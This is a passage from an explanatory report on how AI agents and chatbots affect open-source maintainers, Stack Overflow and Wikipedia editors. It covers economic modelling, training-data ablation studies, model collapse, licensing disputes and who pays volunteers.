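where *z* is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and *θ* is how readily people switch when one way is better. If the agent is exactly as good as direct use, *z* is 1 and half the users choose it. If *θ* is 3.5 and the agent is 20% more productive, *z*^*θ* is 1.2^3.5, or about 1.89, and *v* is 1.89/2.89, or about 0.65.

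In their long-run analysis, Koren and colleagues assume that only direct users bring developers a reward. In the example, 35% of users are still direct, so the average reward per user and the number of published packages both fall to 35% of their previous levels. The other results depend on how easily one package can replace another, how much new software relies on existing software, and how unequal packages are in quality. With the paper's preferred values for these, developers start about 30% as many packages as before, and the average quality of published packages falls by about 5%.

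Users also end up worse off. Being able to use an agent makes any given package about 35% more useful to them, but they have far fewer packages to choose from, so their overall benefit falls by about 37%. Each person still does better by using the agent, since one person's choice hardly affects any maintainer, but the harm comes from everyone doing it. The same calculation with other values of *z* shows that better agents make this worse.

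| Agent's productivity compared with direct use | Users who choose the agent | Published packages, compared with no agents | Users' benefit, compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 1.2 times | 65% | 35% | 63% |
| 1.5 times | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| 2 times | 92% | 8% | 34% |

The model's short-run case is more optimistic. Developers use agents to write packages, but everyone else still uses packages directly, so writing software takes less work and the reward per user doesn't change. With the same numbers as in the example, developers start about 12% more packages, and the average quality of published ones rises by about 4%. The number published stays the same, because more packages compete for the same users and more of them aren't worth releasing. AI can therefore encourage new developers and later drive them away, depending on who uses it. The many newcomers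 sending code to curl fit the short-run case, although they are changing an existing project instead of starting their own.

The long-run result follows almost directly from one assumption. If users who come through agents bring no reward, and the number of packages is proportional to the reward, then losing 65% of direct users means losing 65% of packages. The mathematics helps work out the effects on quality and on users, but it can't show that the assumption is true. Koren and colleagues estimated how unequal packages are in quality from their own analysis of GitHub stars, and took the other main values from earlier research. They present no evidence that the number of published packages has started to fall.

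### The evidence from Tailwind and GitHub

The paper's main real-world example is Tailwind CSS, a free framework for designing web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily while people have asked fewer questions about it on Stack Overflow. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, even though the framework was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down nearly 80%.

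The fall in questions adds little evidence, because Stack Overflow was losing questions about almost everything. Download figures don't show how many people use Tailwind, since an agent or an automated testing system can download the same package many times. The documentation and revenue figures are more convincing. But if documentation visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, each remaining visit brought in about a third as much money, so fewer visits can't fully explain the lost revenue. Tailwind's company sells ready-made page designs, which AI agents can now also produce. Some customers may have read the documentation and decided they no longer needed to buy anything.

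This would still be bad for Tailwind, but the problem would be different from the one in the model. A project that sells something an agent can make will lose money even if everyone reads its documentation. A project that sells help with emergencies, as curl partly does through its support contracts, may be fairly safe.

*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) studied about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, programmers who wrote more code in a given quarter also did more in public, such as reviewing other people's changes and commenting on their projects. After that, this link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 programmers who also answered a survey, the timing of the change matched when they said they had started using AI, and the link weakened most for the heaviest users. It also weakened more for asking for information and help with errors than for making contact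 with new people, which makes sense if programmers were taking those questions to AI.

A weaker link doesn't necessarily mean less public activity. If AI lets someone write twice as much code while they comment on other people's projects as often as before, the link weakens without any drop in public activity. Jiang also chose freelancers because they adopted AI early and by choice, so the effect may be smaller among programmers whose employers tell them to review one another's work. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that people can now benefit a lot from open-source software while interacting less with those who make it.

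### Salaries, upkeep and other motives

Many maintainers earn part of their living from sources that don't depend on who reads the documentation, such as a salary from an employer that relies on the package or a grant from a foundation. If a share *α* of the reward comes from such sources, and people who use the package through agents contribute nothing to the rest, the reward per user falls to 1 − (1 − *α*)*v* of its old level. In the earlier example, if half the reward comes from salaries and grants, the number of published packages falls to 67% of its old level instead of 35%.

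That is much better but still a big loss. Koren and colleagues calculate that if 70% of users relied on agents, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from such sources for developers to keep starting as many packages as before. They believe funding in many parts of open source falls well short of this, but the figures they cite don't really settle whether it does. One is an estimate that large companies made up more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022, but that measures who buys the services, not how much of a typical maintainer's reward depends on direct users. Another is a survey's estimate that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' time. It would help to know how this is divided among projects, since volunteer-run projects presumably get the least.

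The model also assumes that AI makes software easier to write but no easier to publish and maintain. This matters because the number of packages depends on *τ* as much as on *π*. If AI halved the work of upkeep, the number of packages in the example would fall to 69% of its old level, and if AI cut that work by about 65%, the number wouldn't fall at all. Maintainers use AI to review code, but at curl the extra security work has so far been much greater than any work saved.

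Direct users reward maintainers but also take up their time, which the model leaves out. A user who reads the documentation may become a customer, or may send a badly written bug report that takes an hour to understand. Curl's maintainers were relieved when they stopped accepting security reports for a month. A volunteer who never expected to earn anything from a project might welcome losing half the questions about it, as long as people still reported the serious bugs.

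Some developers would publish a package even if nobody else used it, because they wrote it for their own needs and putting it online takes little extra effort. Koren and colleagues count reputation and job prospects as part of a developer's reward, but not the satisfaction of solving one's own problem. Adding that satisfaction to their model would have the same effect as adding a salary, because it stays the same when others switch to agents. But developers with this motive may be less willing to spend years maintaining the package for strangers, which is what most users need from them.

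Recognition keeps some volunteers contributing, and it doesn't have to come from a large audience. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment on German Wikipedia in which newcomers received a symbolic award. The share active the following month rose from 35% to 42%, and the difference lasted through the next year. Editors can still thank someone for an article even when most people read it through a chatbot.

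Contributors may also leave because they object to how AI companies use their work, even if their audience has not shrunk. On the photo-sharing site Unsplash, people whose pictures went into an AI training dataset uploaded less afterwards and were more likely to leave, according to the summary in *Good Question! The Effect of Positive Feedback on Contributions*. This is better evidence than interviews in which people only say they dislike such use. But the result may not apply to Wikipedia, because photographers may fear losing paid work to image generators and few Wikipedia editors have that worry.

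Finally, users in the model choose only among packages that people have published, whereas an AI agent can write a small package itself. That would take even more users away from maintainers, but it would also make the loss of simple packages less harmful than the table suggests. It would help much less with software like curl or an encryption library, where most of the value comes from years of finding and fixing obscure mistakes.

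## Could AI developers do without the volunteers?

The near-disappearance of new questions from Stack Overflow harms AI developers only if they need new questions. The paradox of reuse predicts that they do, and that chatbots will eventually suffer from the damage they cause. The argument has four steps:

1. People read AI answers instead of visiting the community's website.
2. With fewer visitors, fewer people contribute.
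3. With fewer contributors, the community's data gets worse.
4. With worse data, AI models get worse.

The argument is older than chatbots. In *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, written with Nicholas Vincent, Pham dates it to about 2015, when Google had started to show text from Wikipedia in answer boxes without crediting it. Adding a prominent link was a fairly simple fix. The first chatbots had no links, but links returned once chatbots could search the web.

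Good evidence supports the first step. Programmers took nearly all their questions elsewhere, and Wikipedia has lost readers. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, cut visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. According to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), Google sent Wikipedia 22% fewer visitors in 2025 than in 2022, so the summaries may explain only about a quarter of that loss. Human page views fell by another 11.7% in the first five months of 2026.

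The second step holds for Stack Overflow, where asking a question is itself a contribution. It is much less certain for Wikipedia, since the number of regular editors on the English edition has stayed about the same. Tarkowski and Valdelli warn in a white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia organization that the old exchange with search engines is breaking down, but even they list reduced editing among the "more hypothetical" effects.

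### Do fewer contributors make the data worse?

When volunteers leave a community, their old work remains. A copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 is still accurate about the world of March 2023, and it was good enough to help train Olmo 3. Without them, though, the data gets worse over time because pages go out of date, mistakes stay up longer and nobody writes about new subjects.

The harm from losing volunteers depends on who leaves. Pham and Vincent point out that a few people do most of the work in these communities, which suggests that a site could lose many occasional contributors without losing much text. But they also argue that the most valuable contributions are partly a matter of luck, so a community needs many people to get a few such contributions. For example, the only good explanation of an obscure error message may come from someone who posts only once.

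The clearest damage is in Wikipedia's small-language editions. Some have only a few active editors, while anyone with a translation program can add articles in a language they don't speak. In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Its main editor, Kenneth Wehr, had requested the closure partly because people kept adding machine-translated text that was often nonsense.

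Bad Wikipedia text also does more harm to models in a small language, because Wikipedia makes up more of the available text. Suppose a language has 10 million words online, 6 million of them on Wikipedia, and half of those are bad translations. Then bad translations make up 30% of the online text in that language. In Olmo 3's training mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the tokens, so if half of that text had been nonsense, it would have been 0.02% of the mix. Translation programs learn from the same pages, so one version's mistakes can become training data for the next. A developer can filter out bad translations, but someone who knows the language has to check that the filter works.

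AI damaged Greenlandic Wikipedia, but not in the way the paradox describes, because the site never had many editors to lose to chatbots. The damage is evidence that a community with too few reviewers can fill up with bad text, but it is a reason to worry about larger communities only if they lose many of their reviewers.

### What happens when a source is left out?

Researchers can test whether a model needs a source by training another model without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, did this with the Pile, a public training collection that they divided into nine kinds of source. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole collection and nine more on versions that each lacked one kind. They then trained all ten models further, in the same way, to answer questions, and tested them on 27 sets of questions. The last column below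 divides the change in score by the share of data removed.

| Source left out | Share of the data | Change in average score | Change per 1% of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.14 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −0.39 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | −0.20 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −0.18 |

Leaving out Wikipedia barely changed the average, while leaving out Common Crawl's ordinary web pages changed it a lot. But the collection had about 13 times as much Common Crawl text as Wikipedia text. Per unit of text, the two were about equally useful, and books were more useful than either. OpenWeb also depends partly on volunteers, since it copies OpenAI's method of collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to.

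These figures are rough because the researchers trained only one model for each row. Leaving out Wikipedia lowered scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia by 1.3 points, but leaving out legal documents lowered them by 2.7, which is hard to explain except by chance. Many of the tests supply a passage to read, so the model doesn't have to remember the answer. Code looks almost worthless in the table because none of the tests involved programming.

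Removing Wikipedia from the training data also made the model's output more toxic. When continuing harmless prompts, the model trained without Wikipedia scored 49.4 on a measure of toxic output, compared with 45.4 for the model trained on everything. Removing books or web pages made models less toxic.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found more evidence in favor of ordinary web text. They trained 64 models on different mixes of the Pile's sources. The models that were best at predicting ordinary web pages generally did best on other tests, though the researchers had expected Wikipedia to be the best indicator. This correlation doesn't mean that adding web pages always helps more than adding Wikipedia.

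Their direct comparison is more useful. A model trained only on the Pile's Common Crawl pages averaged 46.8 over 14 tests, while one trained on the mix chosen by the Pile's makers, which included Wikipedia and many other sources, averaged 45.1. A mix chosen by the researchers' own method did best, at 47.3. For these tests of reading and common sense, a developer could evidently have dropped the separate copy of Wikipedia, though the web pages may have included some Wikipedia text.

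The Wikimedia Foundation describes a much larger effect. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, it wrote that when developers try to omit Wikipedia, "the resulting answers are significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". eWEEK's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* (2025) introduces the same claim with "Studies show", but neither article names a study. The experiment by Longpre and colleagues doesn't support the claim, since a loss of 0.3 points is not "significantly less accurate" and they didn't measure diversity or verifiability. The claim about verifiability is plausible for chatbots that retrieve pages from the web, because Wikipedia's articles list their sources, but this has little bearing on training.

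### Why one source at a time isn't enough

Leaving out a source makes little difference if other sources contain the same information. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) removed every page from websites that had disallowed AI companies' crawlers, about 8% of their training text. The average score on general-knowledge tests went from 42.5 to 42.8. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. They think removing the publishers had little effect because other websites republish the news or report the same facts.

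The models were small and performed poorly. One of the tests has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and all three models scored about 32%. Removing the pages therefore could not have lowered their scores on that test by much. It did lower scores on questions that needed information from tables and lists, and adding medical publishers' text late in training made a noticeable difference.

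Stack Exchange seems harder to replace than a newspaper. Fan and colleagues searched before and after the removal for long passages that matched text from particular websites. Matches with *The New York Times* fell by about a quarter, and many of the rest were republished articles. Matches with Stack Exchange fell by about 35%, and the rest were mostly references to other websites, not copies of people's answers. The tests didn't include programming, so they don't measure how losing those answers would affect a coding model.

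Overlap can also make an essential group of sources look unimportant. Suppose a fact is only on Wikipedia and Reddit. An experiment that removes one site at a time gives both a value of zero, because the model can still learn the fact from the other, yet a model trained without both can't learn it. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. Whichever site comes first supplies the fact and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Researchers rarely calculate Shapley values for language models because doing so takes far more training runs. None of the experiments above removed all volunteers' work at once.

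Average scores can also hide the loss of particular facts. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally hurt, with exceptions in both cases. In an experiment with English and Persian, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that removing text at random left accuracy in Persian almost unchanged, at 47.2%, as long as the documents containing the relevant facts remained. Losing one page can therefore matter more than losing a lot of other text if that page has the only account of, for example, a village's history.

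*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) studies removing single articles from a model trained on six million Wikipedia articles. It calls a fact "unique" to an article if a model retrained without the article gets it wrong, and "inferred" if the retrained model still gets it right. Developers need volunteers most where many of the facts are unique.

### Why did coding models keep improving?

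Coding models have improved enormously while activity on Stack Overflow has collapsed. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, even if many of its tasks were broken. These gains seem hard to reconcile with the paradox of reuse if worse data makes models worse.

Models clearly do not need a steady supply of new Stack Overflow questions, so the simplest argument that AI developers depend on volunteers is wrong. But developers still have the site's 24 million old questions, as well as the code, documentation and bug reports that people continue to publish elsewhere. More computing and better training methods can help a model make better use of old material. The effects of losing new questions may also take years to appear, since most programmers still use languages and packages that existed in 2022, though this prediction is of little use if it can always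 be postponed.

Pham and Vincent have a better explanation, which is that people still produce the data but AI companies now collect it. A programmer who fixes a bug with a coding agent leaves a detailed record of what the agent tried, which commands it ran and whether the fix worked. Most visitors to Stack Overflow only read, whereas almost every user of a coding agent produces something the company could train on, unless they have opted out.

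This could increase the total amount of useful data even as the public part shrinks. Pham and Vincent offer that as an impression, not a measurement, and AI companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check it. If Pham and Vincent are right, the community has suffered but the companies haven't, so the damage to AI that the paradox predicts may never happen.

### What the substitutes still take from volunteers

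Users' sessions with coding agents are the substitute that most resembles Stack Overflow, because they cover current problems and come from people who aren't paid for them. But the public can't read, correct or vote on the sessions, so the company has to work out for itself which fixes were good. The agents also spend much of their time working with open-source packages. If nobody maintains a package, even a large number of sessions will mostly document how to work around its faults.

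Developers need less human judgement for tasks that a computer can check. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests. Many of the early problems came from volunteers' work, such as accepted pull requests and mathematics problems that hobbyists had typed up, but models can now write problems too. The method works best for problems with a definite answer that a program can verify. A program cannot verify a recent event, such as the result of last week's mayoral election, by running a test.

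Synthetic data is cheap, but a model can't write about a fact it has never encountered. The models that wrote questions for Olmo 3's training took the content from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model can also write without a source passage, but it then relies on what it learned from earlier text, much of which volunteers wrote or helped to select.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the models of Elon Musk's AI company, is an attempt to replace Wikipedia. Techdirt quotes research that found its articles much longer than Wikipedia's, with fewer references per word. Some stay close to Wikipedia in content and style. Others differ sharply, and the news sources they cite lean further to the right than Wikipedia's, mainly in entries on politics, history and religion. *The Guardian* found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia on a range of subjects, so a chatbot evidently can use a machine-written encyclopedia.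 It is less clear that it should, because readers have fewer references to check the answer against.

The most obvious option is to pay people, and AI companies might be able to afford it. Nearly 250,000 people edit Wikipedia in a typical month. If they spent an average of five hours a month each and a company paid them $20 an hour, the bill would be $25 million a month, or $300 million a year. The hours and the wage are guesses, but the largest AI companies could afford several times as much. They might not get the same encyclopedia, though. Santy and colleagues argue that paid platforms tend to split work into small repetitive tasks, which makes it less interesting, and then have to raise pay and supervise people more closely to maintain quality. Paid experts are better suited to producing a few thousand difficult examples than to writing millions of articles on a wide range of subjects.

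Developers can replace copyrighted books and newspapers with openly licensed text, but this hardly reduces their dependence on volunteers, whose communities made much of that text, as in the Common Pile dataset. In *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*, an article for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, Clayoquot and Bayer (2025) complain in the headline that models trained on openly licensed text ignore Wikipedians' demands. Buying licenses from commercial publishers would reduce the dependence more, at least for news and medicine, but it wouldn't help much with obscure software errors, which few publishers cover.

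### Model collapse, and why old text helps

Relying on synthetic data also risks model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 and Santy and colleagues cite as a reason AI still needs human data. It can happen when each model learns from text that the previous model wrote, because rare material gradually disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. If a model writes 1,000 new documents and mentions the fact at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain it. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

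Small errors also accumulate. For example, each model in a series might estimate the average length of a beetle species from a batch of measurements. The first batch is real, and the previous model generates each later one. If every model learns only from the latest batch, each adds as much random error as the first, so the expected squared error after *k* models is *k* times that of the first model.

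The usual reply is that nobody has to throw the original data away. If each model instead learns from the real batch and all the made-up ones together, the newest batch is only 1/*k* of the data, and the squared error is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²

After ten models, the error is 1.55 times its starting value instead of ten times, and it never exceeds about 1.65 times, however many models follow. Real language models are much more complicated, but the reason for keeping the original data is the same.

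Using text from before chatbots is a good answer to the fear that AI-written text will ruin English-language models, because developers already have enormous amounts of it. But they still depend on what volunteers wrote years ago. This approach helps much less in Greenlandic, which has very little original text to keep, and old text doesn't cover anything that has happened since it was written.

### How much do developers need new work?

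Developers can depend on volunteers' existing work without depending on new contributions. Pham and Vincent distinguish a stable part of the data, such as English grammar, from a part that changes. A developer with an old copy of Wikipedia already has most of the stable part. New contributions matter for recent events, new software and disputed facts.

The best evidence that models go out of date comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the models on news, social media posts and scientific papers from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the training text and the test, even though every model had extra training on examples from the same period as the test. The effect was much weaker in a tiny model, so it may be stronger in today's large ones. But the experiment changed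 the date of all the web text, so it can't separate the effect of volunteers' new work from that of everyone else's.

Recent events are probably the easiest to cover without volunteers, because newspapers and governments report them and a chatbot can look them up. New software is harder because a package's official documentation explains how it should work, not the problems people discover by using it. Coding agents can now discover some of these problems by running the software, but their records stay with the companies that operate them.

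When facts are disputed, Wikipedia's editors argue about which sources to trust and how to describe the disagreement, and the article records the result. If fewer people take part, the surviving version may be the one preferred by whoever cares most. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined how advocates' Wikipedia edits on animal welfare could influence models. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Extra training on animal-welfare text lowered a model's perplexity on such text from 11.9 to 8.4, while it was 12.4 after training on other text. A model can get better at predicting an advocate's sentences without becoming more likely to endorse them, so this is only weak evidence of influence on a model's values.

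An experiment could measure the need for new work directly. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends in 2024 and continue its training on text from the next two years, in three versions:

- The first version gets all the new text.
- The second gets none of what volunteers wrote or revised in those years, and other new text makes up the difference.
- The third gets the best substitutes that a developer could afford, such as paid experts' answers and synthetic data, in place of the volunteers' new work.

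All three would keep the older Wikipedia articles, forum posts and code. Comparing the first with the second would show how much the new work helps, and comparing the first with the third would show how much developers need it. Fan and colleagues used a similar method when they added publishers' text to a partly trained model, which costs much less than training one from scratch.

The questions should cover events, software and disputes from those two years. The people writing them should work from official records or by running the software, because questions taken from Wikipedia would favor the model trained on it. With 10,000 questions and models that get about half of them right, a two-point difference would be nearly three times the sampling error. Researchers would also need to train each version more than once, since scores vary by chance between training runs. They would need to filter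 out copies of the volunteers' pages that appear on other websites, too.

They should also run the test with web search turned on, which is closer to how people use chatbots, while blocking the second and third versions from the volunteers' sites. The gap would probably be small for questions about national elections. It could be much larger for questions about a fault in a new package if the only explanation is in a maintainer's reply to a bug report.

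## Who pays for the volunteers' work, and what terms can they set?

Even if an experiment showed exactly how much AI models depend on volunteers' new work, the work's monetary value would still be unclear. Economists can value unpaid work by what it would cost to replace or by the total amount it saves its users. For open-source software, these two figures differ by a factor of about 2,000.

### What is the work worth?

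In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own version. According to The Decoder, they used one dataset of open-source code inside companies' products and another of code on companies' websites. They based the cost on the amount of code, according to Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars*.

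If a package would cost $100,000 to replace and 2,000 companies use it, its value to users, calculated this way, is $200 million. That figure assumes each company would write its own replacement, when in practice companies would share one, buy one or do without. The $8.8 trillion estimate is more than two and a half times what the world spent on all software in 2020, so nobody could ever collect that much.

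The smaller figure, $4.15 billion, is more relevant to an AI company considering whether it could replace this code, and the largest companies could afford it. But that amount covers writing the software once, not years of upkeep. Both figures also include code that engineers wrote for a salary, so neither measures what volunteers alone contribute. Willison's *The value of open source software* quotes another finding, that 5% of the developers created 96% of the larger value.

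Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, based their estimate on hours instead of code. They obtained private logs of moderators' actions from 126 Reddit forums, some through a bot that makes the logs public and others by asking the moderators. The logs show when each action ended, so they counted the time since the moderator's previous action as the action's length. If that gap was more than 60 seconds, they assumed the moderator had taken a break and used that person's typical time for the action instead.

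They then modeled how moderators' hours related to public data, such as how often they post official comments, and applied the model to 21,522 active moderators across Reddit. Together, these moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. That averages 78 seconds each, but a few moderators do most of the work. At $20 an hour, the median rate for American freelancers who do similar work, the total comes to $3.4 million a year, or about 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. With other wages, the total ranges from $1.0 million to $4.4 million.

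This figure is a minimum, because the logs don't include answering users' messages, arguing about rules or writing moderation bots. It is also from 2020, so it doesn't include the work of spotting chatbots' answers. It covers only moderation, and the people who wrote the posts spent far more time on Reddit than the moderators did.

The price buyers pay can differ greatly from the cost of the labor. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, Reddit told investors it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years and expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. The 2024 figure is almost 20 times the estimated value of a year's moderation. The buyers were paying mainly for the posts, but they would presumably have paid much less for forums full of spam.

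### Who gets the money?

AI companies now pay for some of this material, but the payments mostly go to whoever runs the website.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives the money | What reaches contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Google, Meta, Microsoft and others | Wikimedia Foundation | Hosting and staff support, but no pay |
| Reddit's data licenses | Google, OpenAI | Reddit | No share of the fees |
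| Stack Overflow's data licenses | Google, OpenAI | Stack Overflow | Credit in some answers, but no share of the fees |
| Security grants through the Linux Foundation | AI and cloud companies | Its security programs, which fund projects | Paid work for some maintainers |
| GitHub Sponsors | Users and companies | Individual developers | Direct payments |
| Support contracts for curl | Companies that use curl | Stenberg and some colleagues | Pay for their time |

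Wikimedia Enterprise sells fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's text, with a guaranteed level of service. The text itself is free for anyone to copy. Google became a customer in 2022, and by early 2026 the customers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*.

Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, more than twice the previous year's, and a profit of nearly $3.9 million. It had 13 commercial customers, including some on trial. Its revenue was 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total and less than 3% of the $300 million a year that paying Wikipedia's editors might cost, on the rough assumptions used earlier. Dividing all $8.3 million among the 250,000 people who edit in a typical month would give each about $33 a year.

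It therefore makes more sense to spend the money on things editors share, such as better tools, though editors and the Foundation may disagree about which ones. An op-ed in The Signpost (2026) proposed spending 25% of donations on the community.

Reddit can charge more because its posts are harder to get elsewhere. It restricts access to them, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic and Perplexity, accusing them of taking posts without a contract. Before its stock market listing, Reddit let some users and moderators invest their own money in shares at the offer price, but this wasn't payment for what they had written. Stack Overflow signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 and didn't publish the prices.

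### What scraping costs

Wikimedia also pays to serve companies that take its pages without a contract. It keeps copies of popular pages on servers around the world, so sending one to another reader costs very little. But scrapers, programs that download pages in bulk, also request pages that nobody has read for months, and the main data centers have to supply those. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that bots caused 65% of the traffic that used the most resources. Bandwidth for downloading images and other media had also risen by 50% since January 2024.

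Much of this scraping is unnecessary. Kandpal and colleagues got Wikipedia for the Common Pile by downloading the official database files, which contain the whole encyclopedia. A company that only wants the text for training can do the same every few months. Scraping makes more sense for a chatbot that needs the current version of a page, but Wikimedia Enterprise sells a service for that.

A website can use a public file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request or pretend to be an ordinary browser. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore slows down access for certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026). In its annual plan for 2026–27, the foundation promises stronger protection against abusive bots.

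Blocking scrapers can also keep out human readers. The writer Molly White points out in *Wait, not like that* that a puzzle that checks whether a visitor is human can keep out disabled readers, and that a paywall keeps out poor ones. Small projects have the hardest choice, since they may not have an engineer who can tell a scraper from a reader. If they don't, the volunteer who maintains the server has to tell them apart, which takes time away from the project.

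### Money for maintainers

Open-source maintainers can receive money more directly than Wikipedia's editors, but the amounts have often been tiny. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the world's internet traffic, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014. Khattar and Kostakis note that the emergency funding that followed was short-lived.

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the hourly rate the Django Software Foundation offered its contractor, this would pay about 76 people for a year. If a small share of developers creates most of the value, 76 people in the right projects could do a lot, but that is still few people compared with the number of projects that have to deal with AI-assisted reports.

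Companies also give maintainers free AI tools, which cost the company little but can take up the maintainers' time. Anthropic's free scanner, for example, left curl's maintainers with a backlog of bugs to fix. Maintainers would probably get more out of a scanner that came with money to pay someone to fix the bugs it found.

GitHub Sponsors lets people pay individual developers. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that sponsorship increased developers' activity only slightly and briefly. Most developers agreed that it could motivate them but were unhappy with the amounts, so the result is weak evidence about what a proper salary would do. Some of those who didn't take part said they didn't need the money, or that they liked open source because it wasn't about money.

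### What an open license lets volunteers demand

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow publish under Creative Commons licenses that allow anyone to copy, change and sell the text, provided they credit the source (attribution) and release any adapted version they publish under the same license (share-alike). Many open-source licenses, including Django's, require little more than keeping the copyright notice.

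None of these conditions excludes AI companies. They give contributors so little say mainly because they apply only to uses that would otherwise infringe copyright. In the United States, fair use permits some copying without the owner's permission. If training a model is fair use, a developer doesn't need the license and can ignore its conditions. White notes that Creative Commons itself holds that training should count as non-infringing by default.

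The US government agrees. In a filing in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, it advised the court that training on copyrighted text is "highly transformative", which favors fair use, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*. The advice covered training but not a model's output.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked to submit a brief supporting neither side in the same case. Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026) describes its three main arguments. The first is that training was likely fair use. The second is that fetching a web page and reproducing it in an answer likely was not, so a chatbot that does this with Wikipedia would have to give credit and keep the material under the same license. The third is that copying a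 page from a website should not by itself count as a "use" under copyright law.

As of early November, the judge hadn't decided whether to accept the brief. If courts adopted the second argument, they would address the problem behind the paradox of reuse, because credit gives readers a way back to the community. The third would make it harder for anyone, including Wikimedia, to use copyright against scrapers, so Wikimedia would have to rely on blocking them and selling better access, both of which it already does.

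Even a complete victory on retrieval would have limits, because copyright protects wording and not facts. A chatbot can give the population of Peru in its own words without having to credit anyone. The username fix for Django changed one symbol at the end of a pattern, which is almost certainly too little for copyright to protect. Much of volunteers' most useful work is short and factual, so licenses cover it poorly.

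White argues that contributors should not choose a stricter license, such as one that forbids commercial use. Companies have already trained on works whose owners reserved all rights, so a noncommercial license is unlikely to deter them. But it would stop a small publisher from printing a cheap textbook. Creative Commons is experimenting with "preference signals", which let authors state how they want AI companies to use their work. White would welcome these if there were a way to enforce them, but doubts that requests alone will achieve much.

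### The answers that people tried to delete

Stack Overflow's users learned in May 2024 that they had little control over their answers. When the company announced its agreement with OpenAI, some users tried to delete their answers, and others replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts.

The users had written the answers and still owned the copyright, but on joining they had agreed to license their posts permanently. The site's rules also treat wrecking a useful answer as vandalism, even when its author does it. There are good reasons for this rule, which protects programmers looking for help as well as the company's deal. An answer may have helped thousands of people, other users may have corrected it, and the person who asked the question never agreed to lose it.

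Deleting the answers would not have achieved much, and would mostly have taken them away from people, because years of public copies already existed. Kandpal and colleagues used some of these copies, from the Internet Archive, in 2025.

Two months later, the company began asking people who downloaded its public data to agree not to train language models on it, although by then it was selling the same material to AI developers. The license on the posts contains no such restriction, and contributors had never asked for one.

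### When withholding work could succeed

The Stack Overflow protest was an attempt to use data leverage, the power people have over a company that depends on their data. They can withhold the data, give it to a competitor, or deliberately spoil it. Contributing more slowly is a milder form of withholding. *Data Leverage* discusses all three options more hopefully than the protest would suggest, though it came out before chatbots made the question urgent.

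Withholding general text has little effect because each additional page helps a model less than the one before. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, OpenAI found that when data is the only thing limiting a model, its prediction error falls roughly as

*D*^−0.095

where *D* is the amount of training text. A strike that removed 10% of the text would therefore raise the error by about 1%, and one that removed half would raise it by about 7%. Since the developer keeps its old copies, a real strike would remove only new text. It could do more damage if the strikers were the only people writing about something, such as a new software package.

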